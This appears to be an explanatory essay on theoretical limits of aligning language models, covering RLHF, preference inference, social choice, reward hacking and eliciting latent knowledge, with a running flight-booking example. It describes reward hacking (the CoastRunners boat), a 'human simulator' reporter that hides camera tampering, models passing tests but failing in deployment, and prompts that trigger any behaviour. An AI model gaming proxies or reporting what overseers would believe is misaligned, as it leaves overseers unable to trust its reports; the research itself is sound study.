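# Limits on aligning language models with human intentions, and what models know about their own limits

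## What would count as a fundamental limit on aligning a language model?

Aligning an AI system means making it behave as the people it serves intend. Much current work on alignment concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies now also use these models as agents that write software and carry out tasks over many steps. Several papers with words like "impossibility" and "fundamental limitations" in their titles present theorems that each rule out some form of perfect alignment. Other papers, mostly separate from these, test whether language models can tell what they know and what they can do. How much each theorem rules out depends on what its terms mean, starting with "language model" and "intend".

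### From predicted text to answered requests

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It works on tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and gives, for any sequence of them, the probability of each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole passage, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, writes in essence as

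P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

To generate text, a computer draws a token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make a huge collection of mostly web text as probable as possible. A prompt is text the user supplies. It conditions the model's next tokens without changing the parameters.

Pretraining alone does not make a model answer questions. Lambert shows two models continuing the same words, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through post-training (further training meant to make a model helpful and safe), named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.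 Both models produced the correct name, but only Tülu's response was something a person asking the question would want to read.

The best-known recipe for closing that gap is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning shifted GPT-3's probabilities towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. Lambert's version of the objective is to maximise

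expected reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how strongly the training penalises movement. It worked well by the standards of the time. Labelers preferred the outputs of the largest resulting model to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

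Post-training has since grown, and by 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of it. RLHF is now used alongside reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Where the goal is hard to check, training still optimizes a proxy reward, a measurable score used in place of what people want. Lambert calls the RLHF reward "at best a proxy objective". Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their score mostly represented the preferences of their own labelers and researchers, not any broader notion of human values.

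### What a person says, means, prefers and needs

Suppose a woman types, "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday." *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system might align with, and the right response to her request could be different for each.

Her instruction is to book the cheapest flight. If the cheapest flight leaves at ten to midnight, involves two changes and lands on Saturday afternoon, a system that takes her literally still buys it. Gabriel illustrates this problem with King Midas and with an agent that was trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners and went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. Her intention was to be in Lisbon for dinner on Friday without overpaying, which she didn't say because any travel agent would have understood.

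Her preferences are a separate matter. Her past bookings may reveal a preference for one airline, for which she always pays extra. If she knew that its crews planned to strike on Friday, she would want a different airline, and that is her informed preference. Taking either flight may be bad for her, since her doctor has told her not to fly this week. Morally, the system ought not to make the purchase at all if the stored card belongs to her employer and the trip is a holiday, whatever she intends.

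Gabriel doesn't think intention can be the whole goal, because people form intentions that are misinformed, irrational or harmful. He favours principles that combine several of the six. His argument is about what AI systems should do and leaves open whether anyone can reliably get a model to do what its user means. Most of the impossibility results bear on whether this can be done. Ouyang and colleagues also use "intention" more broadly, counting staying truthful and avoiding harm among a user's implicit intentions, which brings in some of what Gabriel would class as interests or values.

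A review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), found that the literature uses values, goals and preferences interchangeably as the target of alignment. This matters for theorems, because a result about one target may not hold for another. RLHF collects preferences, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by what a person has learned to settle for). A proof that comparisons between outputs can't determine an intention would establish a limit on only that kind of evidence. The woman could still provide another kind by adding "and I need to be there for dinner".

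### Impossible for whom, and by what means?

The strongest kind of limit is that no system can have some property, usually because the requirements contradict each other. Social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences, has many limits of this kind. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites a recent result by Qiu that, under realistic constraints on learning, no mechanism for aggregating preferences satisfies a set of natural fairness and independence conditions all at once. Better engineering can't remove a contradiction, so the only way out is to give up or weaken a condition. Qiu's result concerns a system that must serve many people who disagree, so it has no obvious bearing on the case of one woman and her flight.

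Other results rule out only a class of methods. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider how to train a model to be honest, meaning that it reports what it believes, even about facts its trainers can't observe. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. Developers might avoid this limit by also examining the inside of the network, or by accepting less than certainty.

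Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also use "fundamental" in this class-relative way. They call a problem fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. One example is that people judge difficult work badly. In a study they cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is imprecise, and they class careless labelling mistakes as tractable even though nobody can eliminate them entirely. If RLHF has a fundamental problem in this sense, another method could still align the model, or other safety measures could compensate for the problem.

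Other limits allow a task to be done, but only with some minimum error rate or amount of resources. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, nobody can expect to predict individual tosses correctly more than 70% of the time, however much they know about coins. Casper and colleagues describe a looser example from RLHF, where a finite budget forces a choice between collecting feedback efficiently and including long conversations.

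A drop in performance after alignment training is not enough to show a fundamental limit. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and called this an "alignment tax". They then removed much of the drop by mixing some of the original pretraining objective back in. To show a fundamental limit, someone has to argue that every variant of the method causes such a drop.

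### "For every" and "there exists"

Impossibility results are built from the phrases "for every" and "there exists", and what a result proves depends on what each phrase ranges over and which comes first. If for every lock there exists a key that opens it, it doesn't follow that there exists one key that opens every lock, still less that a burglar has it.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove under certain assumptions that for any behaviour a model has some chance of showing, there exist prompts that trigger it. These prompts can be any string of text, including strings that no ordinary user would type. Friedl and colleagues prove, roughly, that every training strategy in the class they consider might produce at least one agent that isn't honest. A strategy that yielded honest agents 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent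 with this theorem. It doesn't follow that every agent such a strategy produces is dishonest, which would be a much bleaker result. The theorem also concerns agents that act optimally under every possible change in their environment, an idealisation that real models don't meet.

A related check is whether a result concerns the worst case or the usual one. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), which argues from worst-case computational complexity, considers the objection that a problem can be hard in the worst case but manageable in practice. Its example is Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that programmers use because it is typically fast, although in the worst case it needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the list's length. The paper gives several reasons why advanced AI is different. A highly capable system is an optimiser, so it searches for inputs that maximise its objective instead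 of encountering inputs at random. One failure might be catastrophic. A system might also look aligned in tests and go wrong only in deployment.

The point about catastrophe seems right wherever a single failure would be irreversible. The point about search is weaker. *The Alignment Trap* makes capable systems powerful optimisers "by definition", but a definition can't establish whether a particular model searches for the inputs on which its own alignment fails. People who attack models do search for such inputs, so a worst-case theorem is highly relevant to a model facing determined attackers. It is almost no help in estimating how often a model will fail at ordinary tasks such as booking flights.

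### What a model might know about itself

A language model's self-knowledge is its ability to judge correctly what it knows, what it can do, how it behaves or what state it is in. A model could have one of these four abilities without the others.

The most familiar case is knowledge of facts, such as whether the Lisbon fare includes a cabin bag. A model may or may not know the answer, and it may or may not be able to tell whether it knows. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) separates two versions of this. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular answer is correct, which is a judgement about the world. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it gives that it will answer a question correctly, before any answer has been proposed. That is a judgement about the model itself, although Kadavath and colleagues note that a model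 could do well at it just by learning which questions are hard for everybody.

A model's knowledge of its abilities is about which tasks it can do, such as whether it can get through an airline's checkout page. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measure it through in-advance confidence, the model's estimate of its chance of success before it tries. Knowledge of its behaviour is about what it will do, such as whether it will buy the next fare up or go back and ask if the cheap fare sells out halfway through. A model might predict correctly that the payment will succeed without knowing that it tends to spend money without checking.

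Knowledge of internal states would include, for instance, knowing whether the reason a model gives for choosing a flight matches the computation that produced the choice. An accurate report isn't enough to establish this kind of knowledge, because an outside observer might have guessed the same thing from the model's inputs and outputs. The stronger claim is that the model has privileged access, meaning information about its own states that such an observer lacks.

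### Two ways to be right about one's chances

For facts and tasks, researchers mostly score a model's self-knowledge by comparing its stated confidence with its results. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a model gives its successes higher confidence than its failures. Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

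The two come apart easily. Take three imaginary models that each attempt the same twenty tasks and succeed at the same twelve.

| Stated confidence | Successes | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all twenty | 12 of 20 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 90% on ten tasks, 30% on the other ten | 9 of 10, then 3 of 10 | Yes | 0.81 |
| 99% on the same ten, 80% on the others | 9 of 10, then 3 of 10 | No, overconfident throughout | 0.81 |

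The model that gives 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which tasks to give it. Every comparison between a success and a failure is a tie, so it scores 0.5. The other two models rank the tasks identically. Pairing each of the twelve successes with each of the eight failures gives 96 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 63 of them, the two tie in 30, and the failure has the higher confidence in 3. Counting each tie as half gives both models a score of (63 + 15) / 96, or 0.81. Inflating the confidences without changing their order doesn't affect this score.

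Inflated estimates do change what a model should do if it trusts them. Suppose each task pays a dollar for success and costs a dollar for failure, as in one of Barkan and colleagues' experiments. The calibrated model with the 90% and 30% estimates would take the ten promising tasks and make $8. The overconfident one would take all twenty and make $4, no better than the model that can't tell the tasks apart. Someone with access to its past record could correct for this by treating its "80%" as a warning. The overconfident model is also the realistic one, since every model Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success at coding, and most still ranked their successes above their failures better than chance.

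Even if no training method can guarantee that a model's behaviour matches the user's intention, a model that recognised likely mismatches could stop, or ask the woman whether she needs to arrive on Friday. Some of the remaining errors would then become questions. To do this, the model would need to know how sure it is that she wants the ticket, which is different from the kind of confidence in the table, such as being sure that the payment will go through. Confidence about what she wants is harder to score, because a program can test code but only she can say what she meant.

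A model that suspects it has misread a request also has to tell the user. Casper and colleagues observe that RLHF-trained models can sound confident when they are wrong, and that evaluators may reward them for it. Warning the user requires the model to report its own doubt honestly, so a limit on training for honesty could also apply to the warning.

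## Can human intentions be learned well enough to aim at?

A model needs some idea of what a person wanted before it can warn her that it may have misread her request. Developers get evidence of what people want mostly from behaviour: the text people write, the choices they make and the outputs they prefer. To turn this evidence into a training target, developers must infer what each person wants, combine the differing wants of many people, communicate enough detail, and settle on a score that a computer can maximise. Researchers have proved limits on each of these steps.

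### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose the woman who is flying to Lisbon nearly always buys her tickets two days before she travels, at twice the price she would have paid a month earlier. Her past bookings fit two explanations equally well. She may be willing to pay more to keep her plans open, or she may want cheap tickets but procrastinate. A system acting on the first explanation would keep booking late for her, while one acting on the second would book early.

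Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a theorem about this ambiguity. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

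The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there exists a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always output the given policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. More observation doesn't help, since the theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't help either, because telling a travel agent "I'd like something cheap" is one more action that some planner could produce from any reward function.

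Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones, such as a planner that ignores what its owner wants. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and consider three absurd accounts of a person. She might want nothing and act as she does regardless, she might want at each moment exactly the action she takes, or she might want to avoid every action she takes and fail every time. A programmer who already had her policy could write any of these with a few extra lines of code. The true account must also contain enough information to reproduce her policy, so it can't be much shorter than they are.

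They also prove that simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a pair (p, R) fits her behaviour, so does (−p, −R), which describes someone who wants the reverse of everything she seems to want and always chooses the option she likes least. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, so choosing the simplest account would favour the absurd ones. They argue for this conjecture but don't prove it. A sensible account would have to include the exact size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. If the conjecture is false, the accounts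 are tied on simplicity, so simplicity still can't be used to choose between them.

The way out, which Armstrong and Mindermann recommend themselves, is to add assumptions about how people err. They call these normative assumptions. People must already share some, since they regularly agree that a friend is procrastinating. RLHF contains one too. Its reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers output A to output B is

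P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two outputs. If A is better by 1, a labeler picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3, 95% of the time. On this assumption people make random mistakes but choose the better output more often than not, which immediately rules out the woman who always picks what she likes least.

Mistakes that aren't random remain a problem, like those of the evaluators who missed critical errors in summaries. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to their judgements would score many flawed summaries as good, and collecting more of the same judgements would only make those scores more certain. Some researchers have therefore modelled specific biases, such as giving too little weight to the future. Others start with a model of a planner that makes random errors, then adjust it to fit the data.

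Developers could also ask people which of their own choices were mistakes. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, so someone would still have to decide which answers to trust. The theorem rules out inferring preferences from behaviour with no assumptions, which no practical system attempts, but it doesn't show that decent assumptions are hard to find. It does mean that developers have to choose part of the target, because they can't discover all of it by watching people more closely. The same limit applies to inferring whatever aims a model has from its behaviour.

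### Pooling people who disagree

RLHF usually fits a single reward model to everyone's comparisons. Suppose sixty per cent of labelers rank three outputs in the order A, B, C, and the other forty per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C.

A reward model fitted to these comparisons still gives B the highest score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that learning from pooled comparisons ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule. When labelers compare every pair equally often, an output's Borda score is the sum of its win rates against each of the other outputs. The last column shows the rewards that solve the Bradley–Terry equations for this example, with C's reward set to zero.

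| Output | Share of labelers who prefer it | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.4 | 0 |

The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. The model puts B ahead of A because everyone prefers B to C.

Scoring B above A isn't obviously a mistake. Nobody ranks B last, while forty per cent of people rank A last, so someone who values compromise might well choose B. The role of C is harder to defend. If the developer had never shown anyone C, the same labelers with the same opinions would have produced a reward model that scores A above B. Which of two behaviours the model learns to favour can therefore depend on what else was in the dataset.

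Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which founded modern social choice theory in the 1950s, shows that trouble of this sort is unavoidable. It concerns rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one common ranking. Arrow required that a rule work for every possible combination of rankings, put x above y if everyone does, order x and y based only on how individuals order those two, and not let any single person dictate the result. No rule meets all four conditions. Borda count fails the third, as C showed. Majority voting on each pair meets the third but can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

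*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that several differences between Arrow's setting and RLHF affect how the classic theorems carry over. In an ordinary election every voter ranks the same few candidates, whereas a labeler sees a tiny fraction of the outputs a model could produce, and the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) brings the theory closer to this case by treating the data as a sample of person-issue pairs, from which a system must learn to decide for a whole population. Qiu's impossibility result, which comes from this paper, shows that Arrow's problem remains when the system learns from a sample.

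Comparisons also don't record how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of students, a minority of whom have low incomes and care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of US government aid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 20% of students who could get a grant gains 10 from the mention, and each of the others loses 1 in wasted reading. The average student gains 1.2, but 80% prefer the answer without the mention, so the reward model learns to favor leaving it out.

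One response is to collect a different kind of evidence. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists kinds of input other than rankings that social choice theorists have learned to combine, including approvals, grades and probabilities. If students graded the two answers, a system that averaged the grades would mention the grants. But one person's 10 may be another's 6, and anyone who knows how the system works has a reason to exaggerate. *Distributional Preference Learning* instead proposes giving each output a spread of scores rather than a single number, so that developers can at least see where people disagree.

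#### When everyone agrees and training still gets it wrong

Arrow's unanimity condition, also called Pareto optimality, requires that if everyone prefers x to y, x gets the higher reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed that linear reward models can violate this condition even with perfect optimisation, although it sounds like the easiest of Arrow's conditions to meet. A linear reward model scores each output by a weighted sum of its features.

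*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this can happen. Its simplest case has one voter and three outputs. Suppose the features are detail and politeness, and the voter gives them weights of 0.1 and 1. Output a is one unit more detailed than output b and equally polite. Output c is 0.01 units less detailed than b and 0.01 units more polite. The voter therefore prefers a to c and c to b.

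The next step is to fit weights to these three comparisons, with a cap on their overall size. In the two comparisons that involve a, the difference is large and almost entirely in detail. The difference between b and c is tiny, and that comparison hardly affects the training loss (the penalty for poor predictions). The best fit therefore puts nearly all of the capped weight on detail, about 1.00 against 0.004 on politeness, and ranks b above c, which is the opposite of what the only voter wanted.

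Real training may not explicitly cap rewards, but disagreement has much the same effect. If two voters disagree about a pair of outputs, any large gap between the rewards goes against one voter's preference, so training keeps the gaps small. The comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences then have the most influence on how training distributes the limited range of rewards.

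Making the reward model more flexible doesn't fully solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from 2 up and suitably bounded parameters, there are datasets on which the best-fitting reward violates a unanimous preference. They build a different dataset for each degree d, with d(d + 1) + 2 outputs and two groups of voters who disagree about every pair of outputs but one. They don't produce a single dataset on which reward models of every size fail. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* cites earlier work showing that Pareto optimality holds when the model can give each output any reward.

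These datasets are contrived, so the theorem doesn't show how often commercial reward models override unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy also find that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and all involve differences of equal size, under some further assumptions. Even then, linear rewards can contradict a consistent majority. These conditions are idealised, but the result suggests that developers could avoid some failures by choosing which outputs to compare.

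Hollender and Kraiczy also count written principles as voters. In training guided by principles, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, each principle (be helpful, be honest, avoid harm) "votes" on which output is better, so a company with only three principles can run into the problem too.

#### A claim about moral disagreement

In the position paper *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim that no single model can be morally aligned with all groups of people. In their framework, each group classes every action in every context as acceptable or unacceptable, and a model is universally aligned if it only takes actions that all groups accept. They assume that each group is consistent, that some groups disagree about some action, and that the model can't satisfy everyone with responses that no group finds acceptable.

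As written, those assumptions don't prove the impossibility. Suppose a user asks for a joke, and two groups disagree about whether a chatbot may joke about a saint, but both are happy with a joke about cats. A model that always tells the cat joke meets every assumption and is acceptable to both groups. The impossibility follows only if, in some context, no single action is acceptable to everyone. Such contexts probably exist, for instance where each of two groups will accept only its own answer to a moral question, but that is an empirical claim, and a stronger one than the claim that people disagree.

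Habib and colleagues also consider a model that tries to be fair by dividing its behaviour evenly among N groups. Each group fully approves of its own favoured action, gives every other action a low approval ε, and counts the model as aligned if its average approval reaches a threshold τ. The even split fails every group once N exceeds (1 − ε)/(τ − ε). With ε at 0.1 and τ at 0.5, three groups are enough, because each group's average approval is then 0.4. The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only this way of compromising. A model that always acted as one group wished would satisfy that group and fail the others.

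They argue, but don't prove, that developers should stop looking for one correct set of values and instead set up procedures for governing disagreement. The recommendation has considerable merit. A model can also behave differently for different users, and Habib and colleagues include group-specific models among their proposals. Personalisation would settle many disputes about tone or length, and the woman's choice of flight never required a collective decision. But it wouldn't settle disputes in which one group objects to what the model does for another.

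### How much would people have to communicate?

Even people who agree with each other would need to communicate their wishes. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) measures how much communication this takes. Its framework has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each agent starts with its own beliefs about how good each possible state of the world is on each objective. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs until their estimates on every objective are within a tolerance ε of one another. They must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of failure they accept.

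The agents in the basic version are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. This is deliberate, because a task that is expensive for ideal agents should be at least as expensive for real ones. The first version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), proves that in the worst case they need to exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, whatever protocol they use. The logarithm is there because stating a number between 0 and 1 more precisely takes more digits. To state it to within 0.01 takes about 7 bits. Nayebi also constructs algorithms that do reach agreement, so the bound puts a price on alignment in this framework and doesn't make it impossible.

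For 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound comes to about 66 million bits, or some 8 megabytes, leaving out the constant factor that such bounds don't specify. The N² term arises because every agent has to agree with every other. If a model only has to agree with each person, the total grows in proportion to N, and 1,000 objectives come to less than a kilobyte per person. Nayebi regards the number of objectives, M, as the more fundamental bottleneck. His conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable depends on M becoming enormous, at the extreme with a separate objective for every state of the world.

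The bounds are alarming because D, the number of states, can be very large. A task described by just 50 yes-or-no features has 2⁵⁰ states, about a quadrillion. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, Nayebi derives a lower bound of the order of M × N² × D bits. For agents with limited computing power that learn about a task by sampling from it, the resources required can grow exponentially in D when some important states are rare.

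Nayebi argues that reward hacking (doing well on a proxy while doing badly at what people want) is "globally inevitable" because a finite set of samples misses many rare situations. If a thousand disastrous situations each turn up once in a million samples, a developer who checks 100,000 samples will see about 95 of them, on average, and miss the other 905. Training can't directly correct what a model does in a situation that no sample contains. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on the parts of a task where errors would do the most harm, because no developer can cover the whole task evenly.

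The calculation is right, but a model may still behave well in a situation it hasn't seen. Someone who has learned that travellers hate missing connections doesn't need to see it happen at every airport. Nayebi assumes the best possible agents but the worst possible objectives, so his bounds have to hold for every possible objective, including those whose values in different states are unrelated. Human preferences have a lot of structure, and a learner that exploits it can need far fewer bits.

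A related objection is that pretraining has already supplied most of the information. Pretraining text includes many descriptions of what people want and complaints about not getting it. If human values are complicated but a model can mostly work them out from that text, post-training only has to point to something the model already represents, which takes little information. He answers that a pointer is an index into a large set of possibilities, and that pretraining has to narrow down those possibilities first. The bound covers all the bits, regardless of which stage of training supplies them.

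That defends the theorem but gives little support to the practical conclusion. Pretraining bits are plentiful. A corpus of 30 trillion tokens, at about 17 bits per token before compression, holds about 500 trillion bits, and companies collect it mainly for other reasons. The human judgements gathered during post-training are scarce, and a bound on the total number of bits doesn't show how many of those judgements a developer needs. But the objection also relies on a guess that the pointer would pick out what people intend, and not something similar that pretraining text also describes, such as what people say they want or what their labelers reward.

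### When the score comes apart from the wish

Even after inference and pooling, training still needs a number to maximise. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which occurs when a system optimises an imperfect proxy reward and therefore performs poorly on the true reward. The standard example is the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

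Keeping a proxy simple may not make it unhackable, because a simple proxy can leave out things a person cares about. For example, an airline-booking system might get a reward of 1 if a woman lands in Lisbon on Friday and 0 if she doesn't. This reward leaves out her mild preference for a direct flight.

| Booking | Worth to her | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, lands on Friday | 10 | 1 |
| One change, lands on Friday | 9 | 1 |
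| Lands on Saturday | 0 | 0 |

If the system always makes the same booking, the proxy is unhackable, because the only way to raise it is to switch from the Saturday flight to a Friday one, which she also wants. But a language model draws its outputs at random from a distribution, so its policy is a set of probabilities, and this makes the proxy hackable. Suppose the model books the direct flight 95% of the time and the Saturday flight 5% of the time. Its expected proxy reward is 0.95, and the bookings are worth 9.5 to her on average. If it instead always books the flight with one change, the expected proxy reward rises to 1, but her average falls to 9.

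Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost always true. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), a proxy and a true reward are unhackable in only two cases. In the first, one of them is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same score. In the second, which hardly involves a proxy at all, the two rewards are equivalent up to scaling, as *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes it.

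The proof relies on expected reward being linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of how often the system does each thing in each situation. A linear function rises fastest in one fixed direction. Unless the proxy and the true reward rise fastest in exactly the same direction, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't restore the guarantee, because a smaller version of the same change still raises one and lowers the other, but it does limit the damage. In the flight example, a tenth of the shift lowers her true reward by 0.05 instead of 0.5.

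The theorem holds for nearly every proxy because unhackability is a demanding standard. In the flight example, a system that maximised the proxy completely would always get her to Lisbon on Friday, on a trip worth at least 9 out of 10. *Correlated Proxies* calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" for this kind of reason. It argues that a useful definition would separate reasonable proxies from scores that never had anything to do with the goal, and would count a result as hacking only if the true reward fell below a set threshold. With a threshold of 8, maximising the proxy in the flight example would never count as hacking. The boat in CoastRunners would count under almost any threshold, since it never finished the race.

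Skalse and colleagues also show that useful unhackable proxies always exist when a system chooses among a finite number of policies. The Friday test was one such proxy for the three fixed bookings. But to recognise one, a developer would have to know how the true reward ranks those policies, which is the information the developer lacked in the first place.

The theorem treats the proxy as fixed, but in practice developers change it when they catch a system exploiting it. The woman's employer could add a penalty for changes of plane as soon as somebody complained about one. This works for failures that people notice, but much less well when a model's output is too long or technical for its evaluators to judge, because the proxy then rewards whatever convinces them and nobody complains.

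## Can training on behaviour guarantee honesty where nobody can check?

A developer who can't judge a model's work could ask the model about it. Suppose a model has written a long program, and somewhere in its computation is the information that one function fails in leap years. An honest answer to "Is there a bug in this?" could save the developer days of reading. But it is hard to train a model to answer honestly when its trainers can't answer the questions themselves.

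Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but the vault's machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so an AI system operates it. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system then searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people, and carries it out.

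Some sequences of actions look good on video because the diamond is safe, and others because they tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. To predict the video correctly in the latter cases, the predictor must model what happens to the camera or the diamond, so it contains information that people can't get from the video, called its latent knowledge. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that defeat those too.

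### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, called a reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to see, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight because the predictor already contains an account of what happened, and translating that account into words might be the most natural way to answer.

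They call a reporter that does this a direct translator. But training could also produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. In the easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. When the vault's AI fakes the video too well for anyone to notice, the direct translator says the diamond is gone and the human simulator says it is still there. If people label even a few of the easy cases wrongly, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their errors.

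Christiano and colleagues claim only that nobody has shown training would avoid the human simulator, not that training would find it. They treat the research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a coherent situation in which it fails. One such situation, however unlikely, is enough to reject the strategy.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* show how hard this game is for the builder. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are difficult to predict, or change when the predictor's internal state changes. That ought to penalise the human simulator, whose answers depend only on what a person can see. The breaker responds with a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would think possible after watching the video, and then describes it. Its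 answers vary enough to earn the reward, but the developer can't use them to detect hidden tampering.

### Drawing the problem as a diagram

Failing to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists. To prove a limit, Friedl and colleagues describe the problem with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which variables directly affect others. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables describe what an agent does, and a utility variable represents the reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable before deciding.

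Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed (M₁, M₂ and M₃) and a question Q, and it gives an answer D. The reward U is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Sunshine, Y, affects the measurements, but no instrument records it. The central part of the diagram is

Y → (M₁, M₂, M₃) → D → U.

The question also has an arrow to D, and both the question and the measurements have arrows to U. Y has no arrow to U, because the developers can't base a reward on something they don't observe.

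In a causal diagram, a variable is observable for a decision-maker if it has an arrow into their decision, and latent otherwise. The problem here concerns variables that are latent for the people questioning the AI. Giving them the AI's data doesn't always help. For example, a drone and its operator may both receive the raw points from the drone's laser scanner. If the operator can't interpret those points, the shapes of nearby objects remain latent for the operator, even though the drone can estimate the shapes well.

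The diagram also represents changes in the world as changes in how particular variables behave. If the reports start coming from a hotter country, the average temperature might rise from 10°C to 20°C. If the station's wind gauge jams, its reading no longer depends on the wind.

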